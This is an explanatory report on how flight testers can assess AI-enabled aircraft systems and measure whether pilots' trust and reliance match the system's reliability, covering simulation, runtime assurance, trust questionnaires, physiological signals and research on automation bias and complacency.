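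Whether flight testing is enough therefore depends on the failure rate the function requires. If the invented aid may miss at most one in 1,000 aircraft on a collision course, because pilots also look outside and controllers watch, then 3,000 staged encounters without a miss would support the claim that it meets this limit. For an agent that flies passengers unsupervised, direct testing can supply only a small part of the evidence.

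### What simulation, prior evidence and formal methods add

The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomy describes faster-than-real-time simulation that can cover trillions of scenarios. It recommends running large batches to discard conditions in which the system clearly succeeds or fails, then using expensive live tests for the conditions in between. If live results disagree with the simulation, testers should find and fix the flaw in the simulation, then rerun the affected batches.

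The National Academies committee describes several intermediate methods that developers of self-driving cars use. The developers replay recorded sensor data to the system, sometimes after adding computer-generated objects. For the invented aid, testers could insert an aircraft into real footage of haze without putting two aeroplanes near each other. But the footage doesn't change when the pilot turns, so testers need a full simulation or a flight to see how the encounter develops from there.

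A large number of simulated runs can make a reliability estimate look more precise than it is. A million simulated haze encounters would estimate the aid's reliability to within a tenth of a percentage point, but only in simulated haze. The 100 real encounters test whether the simulator reproduces haze accurately, and they can confirm the simulated estimate only to within nine or ten percentage points. A simulated estimate of 65% would be consistent with the real flights, but one of 90% would not.

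Testers can combine earlier evidence with flight results using Bayesian statistics, which update a starting estimate as data arrive. Suppose simulation suggests that an aid is right 80% of the time in haze, but in flight it is right in only 60 of 100 encounters. If the team treats the simulation as worth 50 real encounters, 40 of them successes, the combined estimate is (40 + 60) / (50 + 100), or about 67%. If the team treats the simulation as worth 1,000 encounters, the estimate is (800 + 60) / 1,100, or about 78%, so the poor flight results barely change it.

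The weight given to the simulator results is a judgement about how closely the simulator resembles the real world, so the team should set and justify it before the flights. When failures are very rare, the flights can barely change the reliability estimate, and nearly all the confidence in it comes from the starting assumption.

Formal methods use mathematical proof instead of sampling. According to the Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems, they can sometimes put a limit on a trained model's worst-case error. For example, a proof might show that no change in image brightness within a small stated range alters the invented aid's output on a given set of images. Test flights could check only some of those changes.

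But a proof needs a precise statement of what the system should do. NVIDIA, the chip company, told the National Academies committee that no known formal method could demonstrate that an AI was "correct". One obstacle for perception systems is that nobody has a complete mathematical definition of how an aircraft looks through haze. Formal methods are more useful for software with simple, explicit rules, such as a monitor that must prevent descent below a set altitude.

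### Deciding whether a system is fit for flight test

If testers can't establish how rare the dangerous failures are, they need another reason to believe that a test flight is safe. Javorsek's flowchart bases that reason on whether they can predict the system's outputs and, if not, whether they can limit them. The testers first categorise all the inputs and the parameters of the system's function, so that they understand every relevant output, and then answer three questions.

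1. **Can testers predict every output from physics, either with certainty or with Gaussian uncertainty?** Gaussian errors cluster around the expected value, and large ones quickly become very rare. If the answer is yes, the system is "simple" or "complicated", and testers can fly it after calculating risk by expected value, which weighs each outcome by its probability. A conventional autopilot on a well-understood aircraft might qualify. Otherwise the system is "complex", and extreme outputs may be far more common than a Gaussian curve would suggest.

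2. **Can testers put a limit on the outputs of a complex system with physical certainty?** If they can't, they must redesign the system, the test or both until they can. They might restrict how far an agent can move the controls, or fly it so high that a safety pilot has time to recover from anything it does.

3. **Can testers predict the limited outputs at all, either qualitatively or with a model that rests on assumptions?** If so, they fly the system and calculate risk from both the prediction and the limit. If not, they can still fly it, but they must calculate risk from the limit alone. In practice, this means planning for the worst output that the limit allows.

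The invented traffic aid fails the first question, because physics doesn't determine which aircraft a trained model will recognise. It does well on the second, because it can only show warnings and has no connection to the controls. But the pilot can still act on a false warning and could turn violently, so the team should also limit the effects of the pilot's response, for instance by keeping the two aircraft at different altitudes. On the third question, testers can at least predict that the aid will do worse in haze, so the risk calculation includes both this prediction and the limit on effects.

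According to slides on flight test safety from the Society of Flight Test Engineers (SFTE), the range of possible outcomes in a complex system is unknown, so its probabilities are unknowable and a conventional risk register is no use. This objection to that calculation is strongest where testers rely on a prediction to lower their estimate of risk. It is much weaker where they rely on the limit alone, because they then need to know how bad the worst output is, not how often it occurs.

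The flowchart assesses whether a flight is acceptably safe, not whether the system works. A version of the invented aid that issued random warnings would also pass, because its outputs would be just as limited.

### Runtime assurance and what the pilot is trusting

Runtime assurance is a common way to set a limit where a system lacks one. The Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems describes an arrangement in which a learned model runs beside a less capable but more dependable alternative, and a decision module chooses between them in real time. The module might check whether the situation was rare in training, whether the input or output falls outside the training range, or whether a tiny change in the input would change the output.

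Hobbs and Li consider this the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers whose properties engineers can't yet prove. They treat Auto GCAS as an example in which the human pilot takes the place of the unpredictable controller and the ground-avoidance software is the monitor.

Testers must then also show that the monitor detects trouble in time, that control passes smoothly to the alternative and back, and that the alternative can do the job. If the alternative is a person, testers must also examine that person's attention, fatigue and reaction time.

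The two components must also fail for different reasons. If each fails once in 1,000 cases and the failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million cases. But two neural networks that learned from similar images may well miss the same aircraft in the same haze. NVIDIA told the National Academies committee that no known technique could analyse such shared failures, and described pairing a network with rule-based software instead. Butler and Finelli had similarly argued that nobody could justify assuming that separately written conventional programs fail independently at very low failure rates.

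Good runtime assurance makes the aircraft safer without making the learned part more reliable. Suppose the makers of the invented traffic aid add a monitor that detects haze and switches the display from the camera to a receiver for other aircraft's transponder signals. The receiver is right in 90% of haze encounters, and the monitor recognises haze 80% of the time. The display is now right in 84% of haze encounters (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60%), up from 60%, but the camera itself is still right in only 60%.

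A pilot who sees only the display may conclude that the camera copes well with haze. That belief would be dangerous near a glider without a transponder, because only the camera could detect the glider. Testers must therefore say whether they want the pilot to trust the learned part, the monitor or the combination, and then measure the reliability of the one they choose. The same question arises with the X-62A, which has automatic safety trips.

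The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomy notes that a validated runtime assurance manager lowers the strength of evidence needed for certification. That is reasonable for judging whether the aircraft will stay within safe limits, but it could leave testers with too little data on the learned component to judge whether pilots trust it appropriately. Testers can recover some of that data by logging every time the runtime assurance manager intervenes and checking afterwards whether the learned component was at fault.

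### Hours per disengagement

Car makers have long reported miles per disengagement, the average distance a car drives itself before a person takes control. Javorsek proposes hours per disengagement as the equivalent for aircraft. The figure is easy to collect and needs no staged encounters, and a sudden fall in it deserves investigation. But it is a seriously flawed measure of reliability, because it counts disengagements prompted by the supervisor's caution along with those caused by the system's failures.

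Suppose the invented aid makes ten serious errors in 100 flight hours, and testers record a disengagement each time a pilot switches it off. A cautious pilot switches it off for all ten errors and another ten times when it is right, which gives 100 / 20 = 5 hours per disengagement. A complacent pilot notices only five errors and switches it off only for those, which gives 20 hours. The aid is equally reliable in both cases, but over-reliance makes it look four times better. Because the score depends partly on pilots' trust, it is not an independent standard for judging that trust.

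The figure also depends on where the system operates. A programme can improve it by flying more in clear air, just as a car maker can by driving more on quiet roads.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) proposed replacing disengagement reports with metrics that give "a more precise picture of safety-relevant events". The state approved its new rules on 28 April 2026, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the metrics include system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. These depend less than disengagements do on how nervous the supervisor was.

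Flight testers could similarly record losses of separation, departures from assigned airspace and interventions by a runtime monitor. They can also learn more from each disengagement by working out what the system would have done if the pilot had not taken over. Kalra and Paddock report that developers of self-driving cars do this. Reviewing only the takeovers would still miss the five errors that the complacent pilot let pass, so testers should also check a random sample of the hours in which nobody intervened.

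## Measuring trust and reliance

Once testers know how reliable a system is in each condition, they can compare its reliability with what pilots believe about it and how much they rely on it. They learn about beliefs mainly by asking pilots questions, and they measure reliance by logging pilots' actions. Researchers have not yet shown that gaze, heart rate and other physiological signals measure trust, although testers can record them without interrupting the pilot.

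### Questionnaires

Razin and Alexander count more than 60 questionnaires for trust in automation, robots and computers, and the evidence for their validity varies widely. Some produce a single score for how much a person trusts the system, while others have several parts, which may show why the person trusts it to that degree.

One of the most common trust questionnaires is the 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Respondents usually complete it after a task, rating each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The first five statements, such as "the system is deceptive", express distrust, and the other seven, such as "the system has integrity", express trust.

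Critics argue that this wording biases the answers. Five statements expressing distrust in a row may affect how pilots respond to the rest. Words like "deceptive" also attribute intentions to software, which may seem odd when the system is a traffic display, and pilots who find a question silly may not answer it carefully.

Combining the statements into one score can also make careless answers look like a neutral opinion. Testers normally reverse the five distrust ratings, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and then average all 12. A pilot who ticks 7 for every statement without reading them gets (7 × 7 + 5 × 1) / 12 = 4.5, close to the 4 that a pilot with no opinion would get by ticking the midpoint throughout.

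The trust and distrust statements may not belong in one score. In *Potential Indicators of Team Trust Measured in a Next Generation Combat Vehicle Simulator*, Crowell, Forster and colleagues (2023) gave the scale to seven soldiers after repeated missions. Ratings of the trust statements correlated with each other (an average of 0.52), as did ratings of the distrust statements (0.32), but the correlation between the two sets was about zero. Trust and distrust may be separate attitudes, or people may respond differently to negative wording. The Army Research Laboratory (2024) has since reanalysed trust data from the scale using two factors instead of one. Until researchers settle the question, testers should report two scores and vary the order of the statements between pilots.

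The Institute for Defense Analyses developed a shorter alternative, the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST). According to Porter and Fealing (2022), in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, researchers had until recently been able to learn about trust only by observing reliance. TOAST has nine statements in two subscales:

- **Understanding (four items):** the respondent understands what the system should do, what it can do, what its limitations are and how it carries out tasks.
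- **Performance (five items):** the system helps the respondent achieve goals, performs consistently, performs as it should and rarely causes surprise, and the respondent feels comfortable relying on its information.

Its developers tested it on a military-affiliated sample and a civilian one. In both, the answers divided into these two subscales, and the scores predicted answers on related measures. This is reasonable evidence that the items belong together, but it does not show that a pilot with a high score will rely on a system appropriately. The understanding subscale is especially easy to misread, because it records how well pilots *think* they understand the system. A pilot who has never flown the invented traffic aid towards a low sun might sincerely say they know its limitations.

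Neither scale produces a number that testers can compare directly with a reliability figure. A rating of 6 out of 7 doesn't mean that the pilot expects the system to be right 86% of the time. Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale, which several military studies have used, comes closer because respondents estimate the percentage of the time a system will behave in a given way. For a calibration study, testers would do better still to name the condition and ask for a count, such as "Of the next 20 warnings while flying into a low sun, how many will be correct?" If 65% of the invented aid's warnings are correct in low sun, the accurate answer is 13, whereas a pilot who answers 18 expects 90% to be correct.

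Research on cars supports asking about specific situations. *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)* found that trust in a particular situation was distinct from general trust in automation. People also gave different scores after watching a video of a near failure than after videos without one. Lee (2025), in *Validating Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument AI Enabled Systems Using MASTOPIA Testbed*, asked about a particular machine and task, such as handling an unverified email that appears to come from the IT department. This made the answers easier to interpret, although some respondents seem to have copied and pasted them.

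Careless answers are a common problem when testers survey the same people repeatedly. After two missions in the Army simulator, several soldiers filled in the same questionnaires twice, and some seemed to choose the same number for every item the second time. Crowell and colleagues kept the first set of answers.

Realistic wording does not guarantee a good questionnaire. As part of research at the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, ranging from a table-top wargame to live firing with armed drones and four-legged robots (*Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, 2025). Existing scales seemed too general for weapons, so the team consulted experienced soldiers and wrote questions that compared the machine with a "battle buddy" on tasks such as covering fire and avoiding friendly casualties.

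The team then ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of answers that rise and fall together, on data from three of the events. One group concerned following the mission plan, another the danger of the device, and another how the device compared with a soldier. The fourth group made little sense because it contained favourable questions about trust that counted negatively. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version might not be a clear measure of trust, perhaps partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once. For example, a pilot who finds an aid accurate but cluttered can't accurately agree or disagree that "the aid is accurate and easy to read".

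### Ratings during a task

A pilot who completes a questionnaire after landing has to sum up the whole flight in one set of answers. In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) tried a single trust rating that participants could update as they worked. Their Continuous Online Numerical Score (CONS) runs from 1 (no trust in the system's recommendations) to 5 (total trust). Participants pressed one key to raise it, another to lower it and a third to leave it unchanged. A prompt flashed 30 seconds after each report.

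The researchers analysed data from 28 people, 13 of whom had aviation experience, who supervised simulated drones searching for tornado survivors. In each 12-minute mission, software recommended flight paths, and its recommendations alternated between good and poor every three minutes. Poor paths might take a drone through smoke or outside the search area. Participants could accept or reject a recommendation with or without inspecting it first.

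CONS ratings were significantly related to these responses, and participants accepted recommendations unread more often when they had reported higher trust. But the evidence for that last link is thin. Participants inspected 81% of the 841 sets of recommendations and accepted only 23 sets unread, and the statistical test treated 749 responses from just 28 people as independent. Ratings varied only slightly with the quality of the recommendations, averaging 2.98 for good ones and 2.66 for poor ones in the first phase of a mission. They did not correlate meaningfully with mission performance.

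Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, used CONS in an F-16 simulator. Their 28 participants included 14 military pilots, who averaged about 1,600 flight hours, and the rest had little or no flying experience. Each participant directed four uncrewed wingmen against enemy air defences. The system combined the wingmen's sensor data into a confidence score for each of five tracks, and a score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack. In some cases the score was misleading and the track was a decoy.

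Average trust was 3.82 in missions with good or initially good recommendations and 2.37 in the others, a much larger gap than in the drone study. The exact comparison is uncertain because the paper's table and text are inconsistent about which recommendations were accurate in two of the four missions. Ratings did not change significantly when accuracy changed partway through a mission. Either the participants' trust was slow to respond or their ratings were. The difference matters for a pilot flying from clear air into haze, but CONS alone cannot show which explanation is right.

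| Measure in the F-16 study | Correlation with correct identification of tracks | Correlation with following recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| CONS, during the mission | Positive, not significant | Positive, not significant |
| Modified Trust Perception Scale, after the mission | 0.41 | 0.48 |

Scielzo and Lin nonetheless conclude that both measures were related to performance. Even the significant correlations do not show that trust improved performance, because they combine missions in which the system was good with missions in which it was bad, and accurate recommendations would raise both trust and performance. To separate the effect of trust from that of accuracy, testers would have to compare people who used equally accurate systems. With a bad system, calibrated trust should be low, and the people who trusted it most should do worst.

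CONS also adds work. In the drone study, participants too often ignored the prompt until a researcher told them to respond. In flight, asking one question after each encounter would interrupt pilots less and link each answer to an event that testers can identify.

### What pilots do

The most direct measure of reliance is whether a pilot accepts or overrides each output. Testers can log this automatically, but an acceptance rate means little by itself. Suppose an aid gives 100 warnings, of which 90 are correct. One pilot follows the 90 correct warnings and ignores the ten false ones. Another follows 81 correct warnings and nine false ones. Both accepted 90% of the warnings, but only the first can tell correct warnings from false ones. The log therefore has to record whether each warning was correct, which also lets testers score how well reliance matches reliability.

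Recording whether people check the raw data gives a more detailed measure of trust. Hartzler and colleagues treat acceptance without checking as a sign of high trust, checking first as a sign of moderately low trust, and rejection without checking as a sign of very low trust. They don't treat what a person does after checking as a measure of trust, because by then the person is responding to the data. Similarly, a pilot who sees a warning, finds the other aircraft through the window and turns away has relied mostly on eyesight.

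How often people check also depends on how much time they have. Hartzler and colleagues suspect that their participants checked so often because the task left them spare capacity. Pilots can therefore look cautious in a trial that is too easy and complacent in one that overloads them.

Pilots' decisions to switch a system off are easy to record but harder to interpret. They are rare, so a short trial may produce none. Pilots can also switch a system off for reasons other than distrust, such as an alarm that drowns out the radio or a checklist that requires it. Testers should log the time and ask the pilot for the reason after landing.

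For systems that fly the aircraft, time to intervene is more informative. Testers should measure it both from when the system began to fail and from the first visible sign of failure, because nobody could have noticed the failure before that sign. They must also keep the cases in which the pilot never intervened. Suppose four pilots take over after 2, 3, 4 and 5 seconds, and a fifth has not done so when an automatic safety limit ends the test at 10 seconds. The four recorded times average 3.5 seconds, but this leaves out the pilot who relied on the system most. The median for all five pilots is 4 seconds, and the report should list the missed intervention separately.

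A slow takeover may have causes other than over-reliance. Safety pilots often let a manoeuvre continue because the test card calls for it, and some people react more slowly than others. A practice run in which the pilot expects the failure provides an individual baseline.

### Gaze, heart rate and skin conductance

Eye trackers record where a pilot looks and for how long. Researchers usually assume that pilots look less often at a system they trust, and Crowell and colleagues cite studies that support this. Researchers in DARPA's dogfighting programme measured pilots' gaze alongside their interactions with the AI.

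The evidence for other signals is more exploratory. Crowell and colleagues examined about 300 physiological and behavioural variables from their seven soldiers, including heart rate, breathing, brain activity, pupil size and speech. Several correlated with questionnaire scores for trust in the automation. At the usual 5% significance threshold, testing 300 variables unrelated to trust would produce about 15 significant correlations on average by chance. The variables that correlated are therefore candidates to test in a larger study.

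Scielzo and Lin tested heart data as a measure of trust in the F-16 simulator. The simulator's metal shell interfered with the wrist sensor's wireless link, and experimenter error left them with usable data only for pilots. They compared heart rate in the 30 seconds before and after participants learned whether a decision had been right with heart rate during the rest of the mission. The difference was statistically significant, but the averages on their logarithmic scale were −0.03 and −0.01, with standard deviations of nearly 0.3. A tester could not use such a small difference to judge whether a particular pilot trusted the system at a particular moment. The difference might also reflect the suspense of waiting for a result.

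Skin conductance rises as a person sweats. Crowell and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who gave unreliable robots low trust ratings also had high skin conductance. But heat, effort and fear also make people sweat, and fighter pilots experience plenty of all three in the cockpit. Heart rate has the same weakness. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) describe it as a sign of stress but not necessarily of trust, so their chatbot experiments instead use accepted outputs and self-ratings.

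Scielzo and Lin describe a preliminary machine-learning model that classifies trust from people's gaze. Its developers trained it using CONS ratings from the drone study. Such a model could spare pilots from constant questions, but it learns to reproduce the ratings, so if people report their trust late or carelessly, it will learn those errors too.

### Asking pilots to predict the system

Knowledge tests measure boundary awareness more directly than trust questionnaires. Razin and Alexander find strong evidence that people who can predict how a system will change over time have better-calibrated trust in its capability. They also warn that too much confidence in one's own understanding of a system can be harmful, so testers should ask pilots how sure they are of each prediction.

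For the invented traffic aid, testers could replay 40 recorded encounters, pause each one just before the aid responds, and ask the pilot to predict whether the aid will be right. If the recordings reflect ordinary use, and the aid is right in 36 of the 40, a pilot who always predicts success scores 90% without knowing anything about the aid's weaknesses. A set with 20 successes and 20 failures is a better test. A pilot who always predicts success then scores 50%, while one who correctly predicts 16 of the successes and 15 of the failures scores 78%.

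Open questions reveal different gaps in pilots' knowledge of an aid's limits than recordings do. A pilot asked where the aid will fail might mention haze but not low sun. The same pilot may still recognise low sun as a problem when shown it in a recording, which would suggest a need for a reminder in the cockpit rather than more classroom training.

Some failures of a learned system have no visible cue, so testers should give the engineers who know the system best the same recordings the pilots saw. If the engineers cannot predict a group of failures, pilots' low scores on that group are not evidence of poor training. Pilots should then be warned that failures can happen without any sign.

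Pilots also learn about the aid from the test. A pilot who has just watched 20 failures in a series of recordings will probably trust the aid less, so the test should come after the flights unless it is part of everyone's training. A good score in a quiet room does not guarantee that the pilot will remember the aid's limits while talking to a controller and looking for traffic.

### From a glance to a belief

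Suppose an AI-enabled aid gives a warning and the pilot looks outside. The pilot may distrust the warning, may be looking out of habit because pilots are trained to look for traffic, or may just be bored with the display. Inferring a mental state from an observed signal is called reverse inference, and it fails when several mental states produce the same signal.

A simple calculation shows how little one glance can reveal. Assume that pilots look outside after 90% of the warnings they doubt and 60% of the warnings they believe. If doubt and belief are equally likely beforehand, the chance that a pilot who looked outside doubted the warning is:

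(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 60%

The glance has moved the testers from 50% to 60%. More glances do not help much if they all come from the same habit.

Other measures have the same problem, and for each of them testers can collect something that narrows the possibilities.

| What testers observe | Possible reasons besides trust or distrust | What helps to separate them |
|---|---|---|
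| Pilot looks outside after a warning | Habit, boredom, a call from a controller | The same pilot's scan without the aid |
| Pilot follows a warning at once | Overload, or the pilot had already seen the traffic | Gaze and workload before the warning |
| Pilot switches the aid off | Noise, a checklist, another fault | The reason the pilot gives after landing |
| Heart rate rises | Physical effort, g-forces, surprise | The same manoeuvre without a warning |

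Evaluators can check results from the behavioural tests, surveys and interviews in the Pentagon's human systems integration framework against one another. Razin and Alexander call combining methods best practice, since surveys capture only what people are consciously aware of. The combination works best when all the measures refer to the same event. If a pilot ignored one false warning on Tuesday and a survey on Friday shows low trust, the two results may be unrelated.

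For example, testers might log a false warning at 10:42, the pilot's glance outside two seconds later and the decision to hold course. Immediately after the encounter, the pilot estimates how many of the next 20 similar warnings will be correct. After landing, an interviewer replays the recording and asks what the pilot was looking for. If the estimate has not changed and the pilot was looking for traffic that a controller had reported, the glance probably did not reflect distrust. The interviewer should ask that open question before mentioning trust, because people readily invent reasons for things they did without much thought.

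Interviews remain the weakest of the three on timing. Mezzacappa and colleagues dealt with this partly by fitting soldiers with audio recorders and body cameras during exercises to record what they said and did at the time. A cockpit recorder can do the same for pilots.

### Whether to measure trust at all

Some evaluators doubt that trust can be measured usefully, and would measure only reliance and its outcomes. A collision might result from a pilot's failure to turn, not from the pilot's opinion of the traffic aid. The two simulator studies give this view some support, since CONS had no significant relationship with performance in either.

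In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, Tate (2021) objects more to the word "trust" than to measuring it. He argues that people who call for trust in a military system may mean quite different things. A commander needs enough justified confidence to authorise the system's use, while the goal for an operator is appropriate reliance. Tate would replace a general demand for trust with a list of claims and the evidence that each group of decision-makers needs for them. He also accepts that a team performs worse when its human members misunderstand what the machine can do, so his argument is compatible with asking operators about their beliefs.

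One reason to ask pilots about their trust is that observing their behaviour is not enough to choose a remedy. Pilots may fail to respond to correct warnings because they expect them to be false, in which case the programme can show them the aid's record, or because they never hear them, in which case it should change the sound.

Defenders of measuring trust also argue that beliefs predict behaviour in conditions the trial did not cover. Suppose two pilots handle every warning correctly in clear air, but one expects the aid to work as well in haze and the other expects it to fail often. Their records of reliance are identical, but the first is more likely to follow a false warning in haze. A measure of trust would be valuable if it could dependably predict this difference.

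Reliance isn't always a dependable measure of trust. Razin and Alexander cite experiments in which people under stress followed robots they did not trust. Reliance observed in trials also doesn't always carry over to service. Tate describes AI systems that helped doctors identify cancers in controlled experiments but raised costs without improving detection in clinics. Researchers have attributed the difference to people behaving differently when they know they are in an experiment, which could affect pilots' answers about trust as easily as their actions.

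A programme can check the argument on its own system. With the invented aid, for example, it would have pilots fly in clear air and low sun, ask each one how many of the next 20 warnings in haze will be correct, and then have them fly in haze. If, among pilots with similar earlier records, those with higher estimates follow more false warnings, the question is worth keeping in the trial. Otherwise, the programme can drop it and spend the time on more encounters.

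## How over-reliance develops and what it looks like in the cockpit

Pilots can over-rely on a system by no longer checking it, by following its advice against other evidence, or by misunderstanding what it is doing. These errors show up differently, so a trial that would catch one may miss another. Psychologists identified most of these patterns in the 1990s by studying conventional automation, which followed fixed rules or a script. The evidence on machine-learning systems is newer and less direct.

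### Complacency

Complacency is the weakening of an operator's monitoring when automation performs steadily and the operator has other work to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, showed that both conditions matter. Forty participants flew a desktop simulation in 30-minute sessions, tracking a target and managing fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which participants had to catch themselves. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for the others.

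After about 20 minutes, participants using a routine with constant reliability caught about a third of the malfunctions it missed, while those using a routine with variable reliability caught about four in five. In a second experiment, where monitoring was the only task, participants detected the missed malfunctions very efficiently whether or not the routine's reliability varied.

Competition for attention probably causes the effect. Busy people attend to the tasks that visibly need them, and automation that behaves the same way minute after minute never seems to need attention. High trust can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also appeared in people whose automation was consistently poor. A pilot could therefore accurately rate an aid's reliability as low and still stop checking it.

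*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, finds that complacency occurs in both experts and novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

Over-reliance is visible when a pilot checks the raw information less often and notices problems that the automation fails to report late or not at all. A pilot using the invented traffic aid might scan outside every ten seconds at the start of a sortie and every 40 seconds half an hour later, yet the pilot's answers about trust might not change. A ten-minute test with a pilot whose workload is light would probably miss the decline in scanning.

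### Automation bias

Automation bias arises when people use an automated cue as a shortcut instead of searching carefully for information. It produces errors of omission, in which a person misses an event because the aid didn't report it, and errors of commission, in which a person acts on the aid's wrong advice. Omission errors overlap with complacency, but commission errors can happen to a pilot who is paying close attention to the aid.

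*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) tested 25 airline pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits. In simulated flights, the automation sometimes failed to load a new altitude, heading or radio frequency correctly. The displays showed the error, but no alert drew attention to it. The pilots missed about 55% of these failures. Later, a false message reported an engine fire while the other engine indications stayed normal. Every pilot who reached that point shut the engine down.

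Afterwards, about two-thirds of the pilots remembered at least one supporting sign of fire that was never there. Testers who rely on a debriefing could therefore record that a pilot checked a warning properly when the pilot had checked nothing. Recordings of the pilot's gaze and of the displays would show whether the pilot had checked.

The airline experiment had no group flying without automation, so it can't show how many of the missed events the automation caused. A later study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick included such a group. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes how 80 students used a basic flight simulator, half with an automated aid and half with instruments alone. When the aid failed to report an event, its users responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, its users followed it about 65% of the time,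 even though the instruments contradicted it. These were students on a simple task, so the direction of the effect is more useful to a flight tester than its size.

Researchers disagree somewhat about what reduces the bias. The 2010 review concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent it. In the airline study, telling pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference, but pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This correlation may not be causal, since careful pilots may both feel accountable and check more.

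With the invented traffic aid, a pilot would make a commission error by turning away in response to a false warning when the sky outside was visibly empty. An omission error is harder to see because the pilot does nothing. Testers can detect it by comparing how quickly the same pilots spot similar traffic when the aid is on but silent and when it is off. If they are slower when it is silent, they are treating its silence as a sign that no traffic is nearby.

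### The first failure

People usually handle the first failure of a dependable system worse than later ones, a pattern called the first-failure effect. They don't know from experience what a failure looks like until they have seen one, and after that they watch for another.

Averaging over many failures can hide over-reliance at the first one. Suppose 12 pilots each receive ten false warnings from the hypothetical aid. Six pilots follow the first false warning, and none follow the other nine. The overall rate of over-reliance is 6 / 120, or 5%, but half the pilots followed the first false warning. Only that warning resembled service, where the first false warning might come after months of good ones.

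Zhang and colleagues (2024) came close to a first-failure test in *Beyond Recommendations*, a study of airline pilots choosing where to divert. They gave each of 32 professional pilots three simulated emergencies and one of four versions of a decision aid. The aid ranked airports with a scoring formula that the researchers had tuned by hand rather than one learned from data, but its many criteria made the rankings hard to follow. In the first emergency, an engine failure, the researchers had the aid give good advice to establish trust.

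In the third scenario, Hamburg airport closed, and the aid made a sensible-looking recommendation to divert to Hanover. But other flights bound for Hamburg would also divert there, and the aid did not account for traffic. The researchers had told the pilots that the aid considered only what its table showed. They counted a pilot who chose Hanover without considering traffic as over-relying on the aid.

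| Version of the aid | Pilots who over-relied |
|---|---|
| Airport information only | 1 of 8 |
| Information and recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Information and continuous hints, with no recommendations | 4 of 8 |
| Hints and recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Recommendations made over-reliance six times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.92 to 39.18. The difference was significant in a one-sided test, but the interval just includes 1, which would mean no effect. The increases with the other two versions were not significant. The result is good evidence that airline pilots can make this error, but it gives only a poor estimate of how often they do.

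The pilots' spoken reasoning shows how the error developed. Most pilots who saw recommendations started from them and looked for objections. In the group that had recommendations but no hints, the two pilots who thought of traffic both set the recommendations aside and generated their own options. Even hints could mislead, as when the aid marked slightly wet runways at Berlin in red and several pilots found the colour hard to ignore, although they considered the runways fine.

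Pilots can agree with an aid without relying on it. In the second emergency, a passenger's heart attack, the aid recommended Casablanca, and 31 of the 32 pilots who had the aid chose it. So did seven of the eight pilots who had no AI support. An acceptance log would have recorded near-perfect agreement with the aid, even though most pilots would have gone to Casablanca anyway.

### When more automation makes recovery harder

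Automation can do more or less of a task, from displaying traffic to identifying which aircraft is a threat, recommending a turn or making the turn itself. The "lumberjack effect" is the hypothesis that a higher degree of automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails. The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend the idea that more automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when people unexpectedly have to take the task back. They had supported this "lumberjack effect" in 2014 with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by performance, then calculated how closely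 the rankings agreed, from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). The average was 0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after an unexpected takeover, the latter based on nine studies. Awareness of the situation also tended to fall as automation increased (−0.29).

These numbers measure how consistent the ranking is, not how large the differences between ranks are, so a tester can't use them to predict how many more conflicts a pilot will miss when an aid starts recommending turns.

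The meta-analysis also looked at six studies in which automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. The routine benefit rose to 0.68 and the recovery figure fell to −0.90, which suggests that pilots are much more vulnerable once the system selects the action. But only two of the six studies measured recovery, so the second figure is based on very little data. It is still a good reason to test a version of the invented aid that instructs the pilot to turn left separately from one that only shows traffic, though it is too weak to predict how much the results would differ.

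Most of the participants in the meta-analysis's studies were students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed nuclear power crews on realistic procedures in a full simulator. The crews' awareness of the situation rose with more automation, and neither the expected harm to performance during failures nor the expected effect on workload appeared. In other work, the researchers question whether the meta-analysis's ranking method can support its conclusions.

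Wickens and colleagues replied that the nuclear study did not test their claim, because the failure was in a plant valve while the crews' automation kept working. The study also had only eight crews and no measure of routine performance, and the crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them less involved. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their sceptical conclusion.

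The objection about the valve is persuasive for over-reliance. A working aid should help a crew deal with a broken valve, so their success is weak evidence of what they would do if the aid gave a wrong instruction. But the defenders concede that their evidence from experts in realistic settings is thin, and they call the question open. Testers should therefore measure recovery with their own system and pilots.

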